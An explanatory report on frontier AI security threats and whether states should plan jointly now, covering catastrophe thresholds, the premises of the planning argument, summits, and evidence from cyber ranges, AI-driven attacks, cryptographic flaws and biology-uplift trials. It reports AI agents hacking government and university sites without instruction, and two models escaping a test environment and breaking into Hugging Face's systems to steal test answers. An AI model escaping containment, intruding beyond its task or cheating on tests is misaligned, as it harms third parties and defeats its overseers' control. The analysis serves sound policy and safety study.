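# The case for urgent global planning against AI security threats, and how much weight optimistic experts deserve

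## What AI security threats, global plans and optimistic assessments are

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a subject of security policy in the 2020s, as AI models gained the ability to write software, find weaknesses in computer networks and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Many scientists, officials and employees of AI companies now argue that the most advanced systems threaten international security, and that states should immediately start working on a common plan to address the threat. Other experts regard the danger as small, remote or manageable with the tools governments already have. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they use words such as "catastrophe", "plan" and "optimist" to mean different things.

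### Frontier AI and the threats it poses

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model handles many kinds of task, from drafting contracts to writing code, whereas most older AI systems did one job each. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose three co-leads work in Beijing and Cambridge, defines frontier AI by capability and sets no minimum for a model's size or the computing power used to train it. The definition also includes the agents and robots that people build on such models. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a task of many steps with little human involvement, using tools such as a web browser. Defining the frontier by capability keeps the term current as models improve, but it means that somebody has to test a model to find out whether it qualifies.

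An AI security threat is a way advanced AI could cause great harm to people or states, through misuse, loss of control or conflict between states.

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, with the AI doing what its user asks. For example, someone with no training in biology might use it to try to make a pathogen. In 2025, several AI companies put extra safeguards on new models because they could not rule out that the models would help such a novice develop a weapon, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts.

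Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, who cannot reliably correct or stop them. OpenAI's agents provided a small-scale example in 2026. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) relays a New York Times report of at least four incidents in which the company's AI hacked, or tried to break into, government and university websites without instructions to do so, in one case during a simple data retrieval task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control more strictly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. By that definition, a break-in that engineers can end by switching off the agent is not loss of control, although it does show an AI acting against its operators' wishes.

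Conflict between states is the threat that AI starts a war, worsens one or makes rivals reckless. Suppose two hostile powers station autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets, on either side of a border, and one weapon mistakes a patrol for an attack and fires. The other side may retaliate before anyone sorts out the error, even though nobody meant to misuse the weapon and its commanders can still recall it. In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that two countries and a limited number of companies hold most of the capacity to weaponise AI (allAfrica, 2026). Civilian discussions of AI safety tend to omit this threat. The World Internet Conference excludes military AI from its study, and the organisers of a UN summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, kept it off the agenda, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity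 to respond* (2026).

Real cases will often fit more than one of these categories. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026), which surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks, classes a harm with weapons and cyberattacks if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon. If the same harm could equally come from an accident or from an AI system with the wrong goals, the paper classes it under "dangerous capabilities". It concedes that an AI that helps to synthesise a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. Sorting risks this way is useful because the cause of a risk shows where to intervene, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) points out. Screening customers, for example, helps to prevent misuse but does not stop a model from escaping its developer.

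Many of AI's harms are not security threats. A hiring program that marks down applicants from one ethnic group does real damage, as does a chatbot that leaks private data, but neither involves an attack, a system escaping its operators' control or a conflict between states. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes job losses under "systemic risks", which arise from the wide use of AI across society, and leaves bias, privacy and copyright out of its scope. Harms that are not security threats can still be severe. Grey and Segerie place biased hiring at the local end of their severity scale but count mass unemployment among the possible global catastrophes. Job losses fall outside the security category because of how they arise, and because the obvious remedies (retraining, taxes, labour law) lie mostly within the power of individual states.

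### What counts as a catastrophe

A catastrophe is harm above a stated threshold, and researchers set very different thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* used two in a single survey that ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. Its respondents included AI experts and superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Saeri and colleagues set a threshold between those two and also cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, an earlier forecasting exercise that asked about human extinction.

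| Source | What counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, major harm event | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Before the end of 2050 |
| Saeri and colleagues, catastrophic harm | For example, more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses | Five years, from late 2025 |
| Grey and Segerie, catastrophic risk | About 10% of the world's population affected, with recovery possible | None given |
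| Forecasting Research Institute, global catastrophe | More than a tenth of humanity dead within five years | By 2030, 2050 or 2100 |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Human extinction | This century |

About 8 billion people are alive, so a tenth of humanity is 800 million, or 16 million times the lowest death toll in the table. "Affected" is also a much weaker word than "killed", because a financial collapse could affect 10% of humanity and kill comparatively few. The World Internet Conference gives no number and describes the consequences only as widespread and difficult to reverse.

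Differences in money thresholds can also cause confusion. Saeri and colleagues would call a cyberattack that cost $120 billion and killed nobody catastrophic, while the Forecasting Research Institute would call it only a major harm event, far below its global catastrophe. For comparison, losses from cyber-enabled crime in the FBI's figures for all of 2025 came to nearly $21 billion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that harms at the same level of their own scale may not be equally severe. A permanent authoritarian regime is at the same level as a million deaths, though it might belong nearer to 100 million.

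A probability of catastrophe therefore can't be interpreted without a threshold of harm and a date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave the smaller harm event a 62% chance by 2050. The median estimate for the death of a tenth of humanity by the same year was 5% if AI advances rapidly, and 1% if progress is slow and AI remains only a capable assistant to human workers. A journalist could report either the 62% or the 5% as the chance of an AI disaster, and the article would be alarming or reassuring depending on the choice.

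The period a risk estimate covers matters as much as the threshold it uses. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% in every five-year period, the chance of getting through the roughly fifteen periods left before 2100 is 0.9^15, or about 21%. A constant risk of 10% every five years would therefore mean about a 79% chance of catastrophe by the end of the century. If one expert says "10%" for the period to 2031 and another says "10%" for the period to 2100, the first believes the annual risk is about fifteen times as high, even though their estimates may sound the same.

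### What a global plan is

A global plan is a set of arrangements that states agree on in advance to detect, prevent and respond to AI security threats. People can easily mistake one of its possible parts for the whole plan.

National regulation is made by one government, even when it affects people far beyond that country's borders. In June 2026 the US government used an export-control directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models from the American company Anthropic. The decision affected users around the world but was not part of any plan among states. A voluntary company pledge is weaker still, since a company that breaks one usually risks little more than embarrassment. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) mentions one example, an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation that AI executives signed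 with President Trump in September 2026.

A treaty legally binds the states that join it. A plan can be a treaty, but it can also consist of common testing methods, a hotline and an agreed emergency procedure. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, said of the framework that Guterres proposed in November 2026, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Global Issues reported him as saying that countries would use the framework to build up their own safety institutions. By the definition above, that would be a rather limited plan, because so much of the response would stay national.

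The most consequential mistake is confusing a plan with a pause, meaning a halt to the development of more capable models. This makes everyone who wants development to continue look like an opponent of planning. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint statement with Norway and other countries, proposes planning without requiring a pause. It calls for mandatory tests before companies deploy a model, shared reporting of serious incidents, and a study of whether to create an international institution. That institution could set standards, enable verification (checks that parties to an agreement are doing what they promised) and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. States that met for this reason might decide on a pause, and a plan could set the conditions for one in advance. But a government can support planning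 while rejecting a pause or reserving judgement on one.

### Four kinds of optimism

An optimistic assessment is a view that the danger is less likely, further off, smaller or easier to manage than advocates of urgent planning assume. These are four different claims, and people switch between them in debate without noticing.

One claim is that the danger is improbable. Someone who makes this claim may doubt that AI will acquire the necessary abilities, or may accept that it will but doubt that any resulting disaster could grow large enough. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey disagreed on the second point, specifically how likely an AI catastrophe was to kill a tenth of humanity. The claim needs to specify a number of deaths, because a person can consistently think 800 million deaths very unlikely and 50 deaths almost certain.

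Predicting that dangerous AI is far off is compatible with any probability that it eventually causes a catastrophe. Someone who expects it in 2070 and puts the chance of catastrophe at one in three when it arrives is not optimistic about the outcome. The policy implications of a late date depend on how long it takes to build a working plan.

Others accept that the danger is real but expect it to be managed by ordinary institutions such as police, courts, product regulators and the companies' own security teams. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents, for example, expected warning events to trigger protective rules before deaths reached the 10% threshold. Low estimates based on this expectation already assume a response, so a politician who cites one as a reason not to respond removes an assumption it depends on.

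The remaining claim is that global planning would do more harm than good. It concerns the remedy, not the size of the danger, so even someone very worried about AI threats can hold it. They might fear that hasty rules would lock in bad methods, or that states that follow the rules would fall behind those that cheat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes part of this worry as the "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The claim counts as an optimistic assessment only in the sense that its holder thinks the world would fare better without the plan.

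Evidence against one of these views does not necessarily count against the others. For instance, a demonstration that AI can break into a well-defended network helps show how likely and how near the danger is, but not whether an international inspectorate would work.

An imaginary expert who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 2% and calls herself an optimist is hard to classify. She is optimistic compared with a colleague who says 20%, but a 2% chance of losing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 160 million lives, and if she means extinction by 2035 rather than 2100, her view is grim by any ordinary standard of public safety. Her figure covers only extinction, so she may think an attack that kills a million people is much more likely. She may also have assumed that governments will agree on controls in time, in which case her optimism depends on the planning that others cite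 her to oppose. Her estimate commits her only to the claim that extinction is improbable. An advocate of urgent planning who thinks a 2% chance of extinction is reason enough can accept that estimate without changing the argument.

### From Bletchley to Bridgetown

International summits on AI safety began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in Britain, where the attending governments commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*, first published in January 2025. Others followed in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. In New Delhi, 86 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration without concrete commitments to regulate, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, where its scientific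 panel on AI presented its findings, according to the research institute IISD. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff, 2026) noted that China had ambitions to build its own governance institutions. Norway and Finland published their call on September 21, backed by 18 other states and the European Commission, and by November 20 the number of states had risen to 32. Three days later, at the close of the Bridgetown summit, Guterres asked UN members to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

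## The argument for planning now

Guterres's one-year deadline makes sense only if delay is dangerous. Advocates of planning seldom set out their whole argument for that view. It has five premises:

1. Advanced AI carries a non-negligible chance of causing severe harm across borders within years.
2. Action by single countries and companies leaves much of that risk in place.
3. The necessary arrangements take longer to build than states can count on any warning to allow.
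4. Preparing them costs less than the loss that preparation would, on average, avert.
5. A workable plan is possible.

The conclusion is that states should begin now.

### Why the conclusion follows

States that accept premise 1 have four options: do nothing, leave the problem to individual governments and companies, wait for a clear warning and then plan together, or start planning together now. If a plan can work (premise 5) and its benefits outweigh its drawbacks (premise 4), doing nothing is a mistake. Premise 2 rules out leaving the problem to individual governments and companies, and premise 3 rules out waiting.

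The argument also relies on the rarely stated principle that governments should take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it averts, unless another option does better. Most people accept this about flood defences. But the principle doesn't specify whose harm counts. A government that cares only about its own citizens may have to pay more than they gain, even if the plan is well worth its cost for the world as a whole.

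Some arithmetic shows why premise 1 doesn't need a high probability. Let p be the chance of a disaster if states make no common plan, L the loss it would cause, r the fraction of such disasters that a plan would prevent, and C the plan's cost. The plan averts an average loss of p × r × L, so it is worth having if p is greater than C/(rL). Suppose it costs $5 billion and would prevent one disaster in ten, and that a disaster would cost $10 trillion. The plan is then worth having if p is above 0.5%. These figures are invented, but on any such figures an expert who puts p at 1% and another who puts it at 30% can disagree enormously about the danger and still both want the plan. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the same point in general terms: an improbable event can be just as worrying as a likely one if it is severe enough. (The reasoning becomes suspect when p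 is minute and L astronomical, since it then seems to justify almost any expense.)

Doubts about whether the plan would work can matter more than doubts about the danger. If the plan would prevent only one disaster in a thousand, the probability of disaster needed to justify it rises from 0.5% to 50%, and both experts should oppose it.

Premise 3 is also essential. With the original figures and p at 2%, starting now averts an average loss of $20 billion for $5 billion. Suppose instead that states wait and pay for a plan only if they get a warning, which comes only when a disaster is on its way. If nine disasters in ten would give enough warning, waiting gives up $2 billion of protection but saves nearly all of the $5 billion, so it is the better policy. Starting now is better only if fewer than about three disasters in four would give enough warning. Someone can therefore accept every other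 premise and still reasonably prefer to wait.

AI researchers know most about premise 1 and the part of premise 3 that concerns how fast AI will improve. The other part, how long states take to build institutions, is a question for diplomats and historians. Judging premise 2 requires knowledge of markets and of how far national laws reach. Economists can help with premise 4, but nobody is an expert on how much money a life is worth. Judging premise 5 requires engineers who design verification methods and people who know what Washington and Beijing would accept. A famous computer scientist who calls an AI treaty hopeless or easy may be right, but her fame in computer science is little reason to believe her.

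### Three statements of the argument

Rafael Reif, an electrical engineer and former president of MIT, argued for planning in a Boston Globe essay dated April 28, *Transformative AI has arrived. It demands urgent global action* (2026). Three months later, employees of the leading AI companies published a short joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest version of the argument. Its twenty-five authors, all scientists and scholars, circulated it in October 2023, and the journal Science published it in May 2024.

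| Premise | Reif | *Pacing the Frontier* | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Danger | Argued from the trend in capabilities | Asserted, for automated AI research | Argued at length, without a probability |
| 2. Single actors can't fix it | Implied | Argued from competition | Argued from competition |
| 3. No time to wait | Asserted | Implied | Argued briefly, from climate change |
| 4. Worth the cost | Asserted | Left out | Asserted without figures |
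| 5. A plan can work | Argued for China, hoped for the US | Assumed | Argued from other regulated industries |

Reif was reacting to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had described as too dangerous to release to the public. He replies that critics who call the risks overstated "entirely miss the point", because later models will do whatever Mythos can do and much more. This is a good answer to someone who doubts the abilities of one model, and events soon supported it. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes an incident that OpenAI had disclosed by late July. Two of its models escaped a test environment, reached the open internet through a previously unknown vulnerability, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test they were taking.

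However, critics may mean that very capable models will do less damage than people fear because defenders will cope. Reif's reply does not address this, since it forecasts what models will be able to do rather than how much harm they will cause. The Hugging Face incident gives these critics some support, because the company detected and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own testing.

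Reif wants talks between the United States and China, informal exchanges among experts from both countries, and an American panel that would report to Congress within perhaps three months. He thinks China would take part because it wants to look like a responsible power and probably fears that AI will destabilise its own society. On whether the United States would, he writes only "I certainly hope so." So far he has been right about China, and his hope for the United States has been partly met. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. They also agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). But they were still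 far apart on global regulation in mid-November, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows. That disagreement would probably rule out binding limits on AI, though a hotline and regular talks could continue despite it.

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* are most convincing on premise 2. They write that AI companies think they may be close to automating AI research, which could make capabilities grow faster than people can understand or control. Society may then need to slow AI development, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down together. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

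The signatories do not ask anyone to slow down yet, which helps their case. Research into verification is much cheaper than halting AI development, so premise 4 is easier to defend, even though they never mention cost. Premise 5 is easier too, because it only has to be plausible that someone can build the tools. But by mid-September one signatory, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, was already urging companies to slow the pace of development, not just prepare to, according to White in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*.

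The statement's website listed 1,171 signatories at one count, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, relays a tally from the evening of July 28 that compares signatures with headcounts on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatories | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
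| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

About 4% of the staff at these companies had signed the statement within a day of publication, which tells us little about what the other 96% think. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves both endorsed it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). These companies know the technology better than almost anyone, but they would also benefit from rules that slowed their rivals.

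The signatories also disagree about how bad things are. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity must coordinate to slow down if it is to survive. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, said he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent not to have a plan for it. Nate Soares of the research institute MIRI complained that the wording was too soft. He said experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90%+ chance of destroying civilisation, and that engineers who disagreed like that about a bridge would close it at once. thezvi replies that the vagueness was deliberate and allowed more people to sign. I think that's right about the tactics, and it fits the arithmetic above, since people with very different values of p can want the same preparations. But for the same reason, the 1,171 signatures aren't evidence for any particular value of p.

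Bengio and colleagues cover more of the argument than either of the 2026 texts. They ask governments to take seriously the possibility that AI will outperform people across many critical fields within this decade or the next, and they describe how such systems might escape control, for instance by copying themselves onto servers around the world. On premise 3, they point out that the world took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and warn that for AI "decades could be too long". They say less about why states must act jointly, because most of their proposals are for national regulators. Their co-author Sheila McIlraith came closer to premise 2 in the University of Oxford press release *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, where she argued that AI is software with a global reach and so needs global governance.

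The paper's whole case for premise 4 is the clause "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation". Whether that is true depends on the preparations. According to the press release, the US AI Safety Institute has an annual budget of $10 million, compared with $6.7 billion for the Food and Drug Administration, so the institute's budget could grow fiftyfold and still be less than a tenth of the FDA's. But the paper includes a proposal that large technology companies and public funders devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use, which would be very expensive.

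Bengio and colleagues' most useful proposal for a divided audience is a set of rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches capability milestones and relax if progress is slow. An optimist who expects AI to stall should expect the strict rules never to apply, so she gives up little by agreeing to them. She could still object that the rules depend on somebody testing for the milestones. Bengio and colleagues concede that current tests can sometimes reveal a dangerous capability but can't reliably rule one out.

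### Asteroids and imaginary dangers

If the argument is sound, it should also justify planning against other dangers that people already prepare for, but not against made-up ones. Planetary defence, which involves finding asteroids that might hit Earth and preparing to deflect them, is a good example of existing planning.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Stuart Russell asks whether people who detected a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069 would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. He was answering Andrew Ng, who had compared worrying about superhuman AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell is right that a distant problem can be urgent if the solution takes long enough. But his asteroid is certain to hit, and nobody has that certainty about AI. Real planetary defence is a closer parallel, because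 governments pay for it without knowing of any large asteroid on course to hit Earth.

Asteroids are a real danger. In 2013 an 18-metre object exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia and injured more than 1,000 people. By April 2025 NASA had found only about 45% of the near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). Warnings are unreliable. In 2019 astronomers discovered one asteroid on the day it flew past, well inside the Moon's orbit. Preparation is cheap: $41 million for NASA's observation programme in fiscal year 2025 and $1.6 billion for a new space telescope. Preparation can also work. Kofler recounts in *Near Earth Asteroids* that NASA crashed a spacecraft into the asteroid Dimorphos in 2022 and shortened its orbit by about 33 minutes.

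Premise 2 is the weakest premise in the case of asteroids. One country with a good enough rocket could deflect an asteroid and protect everybody, whereas no country can make every other country's AI safe. States still coordinate on asteroids and have agreed in advance when to act. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018), from an advisory group of space agencies, recommends a public warning when an object larger than 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. The group starts planning space missions at the same probability if the object is larger than 50 metres and the impact would come within 50 years. It chose 1% as a compromise between alarming people unnecessarily and warning them too late.

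The warning threshold had its first real use in January 2025, when the asteroid 2024 YR4 had a 1.3% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The UN notified its member states, and astronomers around the world made further observations. The probability rose to 3.1% and then fell to 0.004% by February 24. The space agencies had meanwhile decided it was too early to plan a specific mission, so the false alarm did little harm, as Kofler's account shows. A false alarm about AI could do much more if the agreed response were to halt development, because people would lose the benefits of the halted systems, and an asteroid false alarm involves no such loss.

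If a large enough imagined loss could make up for a complete lack of evidence, the argument for planning now would also justify a treaty against invasion by a civilisation living beneath the Earth's crust. Such an invasion would be a catastrophe, no country could repel it alone, and it might come without warning.

Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, calls such reasoning a "mere possibility argument" and points out that people can invent an unlimited number of them. Some are still good arguments. If a visitor to an arms factory puts a newly made pistol to his head for fun, "it can be loaded" is reason enough to stop him, even with no evidence that it is. To tell which arguments are good, Hansson asks whether an opposite effect is at least as plausible, and whether the feared outcome is just as plausible without the supposed cause. The treaty fails the first test, since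 military preparations might just as easily provoke the underground civilisation as deter it.

Vague fears about AI also fail these tests. For example, almost any important technology could lead to a war. The danger that automated research produces systems beyond human control is specific to AI, so it passes the test of alternative causes. The test of alternative effects counts more against a ban than against planning. AI might cure diseases as well as cause disasters, which is a reason not to ban it, but states can develop verification methods and emergency procedures without giving up the cures. Planning could also have bad effects, such as creating an international authority that abuses its powers, and these matter more the more power a plan grants.

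A danger can pass Hansson's tests and still be too unlikely to act on. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, argues that any plausible precautionary principle needs a threshold of evidence above which a feared harm counts as a real possibility. Asteroids easily meet it, because people have seen them hit and can calculate their orbits. The underground civilisation does not, because there is no evidence that it exists and no observation would tell us when to stop preparing. AI is somewhere in between. Models have already broken out of test environments and into other companies' systems, but nobody can use those incidents to calculate the odds of a catastrophe as astronomers can for an impact. A rule that told states to act when the probability reached 1% would be useless for AI, because experts would disagree about whether it had. Capability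 milestones are easier to check, but they measure what a model can do, not how likely it is to cause harm.

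## Evidence that the threats are serious

Three kinds of evidence support premise 1, that advanced AI may soon cause severe harm across borders. The first is observed harm, where people have already lost data, money or their lives. The second is demonstrated capability, where an AI system has done something dangerous in a test. The third is inference from the first two to events nobody has seen. Inference can be sound, as when engineers calculate the load that would collapse a bridge, but it leaves more room for reasonable disagreement.

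### Break-ins on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated computer networks called cyber ranges to measure how far a model can break into them without human help. Its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted weak route, so a model had to find one that the builders had not intended.

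On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave the results for three OpenAI models.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

Twelve successes in a row don't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra never fails, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would manage such a streak about 5% of the time. But the comparison with April is striking. That month Claude Mythos Preview, the model that had alarmed Rafael Reif, became the first to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version succeeded in 6 of 10, as *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports. In November, models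 were succeeding every time on a network that AISI describes as significantly harder, although it can't say by how much.

The improvement seems to extend beyond one test. The security firm Irregular, which worked with OpenAI, tested GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges based on real systems. Astra solved 86 of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. That is a big jump, but Astra still failed more than 60% of the challenges.

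AISI's result has several important limits, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking.
- Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team was watching the network or responding.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, although they still had no login credentials.
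- The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users.

The setup error only partly weakens the evidence. An attack that starts from inside is realistic, because real attackers often get their first foothold by tricking an employee or buying stolen access. But the test provides little evidence about whether the models could have got in from outside.

The absence of defenders is more serious, because a human team might have noticed the intrusion and stopped it within the fifteen hours a typical run took. AISI's test therefore shows that a model can find and exploit a route through a hardened network, but not that it could stay hidden, keep its access or do lasting damage. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since a model that passes a test may be capable of more than the test requires.

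Testing models with their safeguards disabled limits what the results show about real attacks, but that limit may not last. OpenAI controls who can use its models and what they will help with, but nobody has that control over an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. On The Last Ones, open models trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months, according to The Decoder's account of AISI's measurements. A test run that cost about $85 with one of Anthropic's older models cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open Chinese model. If the seven-month gap held, an open model would match Astra around the middle of 2027. But AISI warns that it can't predict from its measurements whether open models will reproduce the most recent jumps, so that date is a guess.

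### Attacks on real networks

For most of 2026, skeptics could point out that AI's new hacking skills were not producing many more attacks. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI would transform cyber operations within months. Software makers then issued patches at record rates, but *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that by late September nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that at the start of November experts had still seen no rise in exploitation to match the number of flaws being discovered.

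Three weeks later, on November 24, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that attackers had taken software that security professionals use to test their clients' networks and combined it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The resulting tools work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run on many targets at once.

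The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses attackers exploited were new, and that the tools did not let them do anything a typical attacker couldn't already do. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The attacks were noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the agency warned that future tools might be stealthier.

This is good evidence that AI makes ordinary attacks easier, which can do a lot of damage by itself. An organisation with a forgotten password on an old server may have gone unharmed for years because no human attacker bothered to look. But the attacks are not evidence that criminals can already do what the Astra models did in Zero Energy. The NCSC's finding is also about attacks that used AI, which could increase without an equal increase in all attacks if some criminals switched tools.

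On December 5, the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) that largely automated campaigns have targeted critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement around the world since at least October. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new official term for AI, so the title does not mean that the attackers had a superhuman system.) Many of the attacks used ARTEX, an open-source network-testing tool that attackers began abusing within weeks of its release in July.

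According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026), people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, and the FBI gave no count of incidents. Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI also did not say which agencies the attackers had targeted, who was responsible or whether it had arrested anyone. The US cybersecurity agency CISA said only that it had responded to "numerous" such attacks.

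Even a full count would be hard to interpret. Investigators recognise AI-driven attacks partly by their speed and by traces such as the word "artex" in file names, so an attacker who slows down and renames the files may not be counted. But public attention to ARTEX probably leads investigators to look for it in cases they would once have attributed to ordinary hacking. Official warnings therefore support the claim that AI-assisted attacks are real and widespread, but not any estimate of how much harm they have done.

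### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography protects bank transfers, private messages and software updates by relying on mathematical problems that attackers can't solve in a practical amount of time. In a joint statement of December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that tests of their unreleased models had separately exposed flaws in some of the cryptography the internet depends on. These flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so nobody can patch them as quickly as a programmer's mistake. The newer US standards, which the government wants organisations to adopt faster, use different mathematics and are not affected.

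Two facts make the announcement more credible than a company's claim alone. Britain's NCSC had already confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Both companies are also moving their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, though they had previously expected the move to take several years. They would be unlikely to take on that much work if they thought the danger was trivial.

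The severity is much harder to judge, because the companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods. The statement says that the weaknesses aren't an immediate threat to the public. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that a National Security Agency notice called the discoveries "a significant threat", while a statement the agency issued with two other federal bodies on the same day found no immediate and widespread threat. Both descriptions could be true if an attack is possible in principle but still too slow or expensive for most attackers, though outsiders can't check whether that explains the difference.

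For premise 1, the most worrying detail is that two companies made their discoveries separately. Luck might explain one discovery, but two within months suggest that any laboratory with a model of similar ability could make its own and might not tell anyone. This is an inference, though a fairly direct one, and the companies hint at it when they write that "American labs are not the only research labs."

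### Help with dangerous biology

Researchers use controlled trials to study how much AI would help someone trying to make a bioweapon. They give one group access to AI models and another only the ordinary internet, then compare how well the groups do on harmless or simulated tasks. The difference in performance is called uplift.

The most realistic such trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks with or without large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Together, the tasks resemble the work of building a virus. About 5.2% of the people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

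AI may still have helped. The percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other, far too few to detect a moderate effect. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore strong evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virus builders, but it cannot rule out that the models doubled a beginner's chance of getting a given step right.

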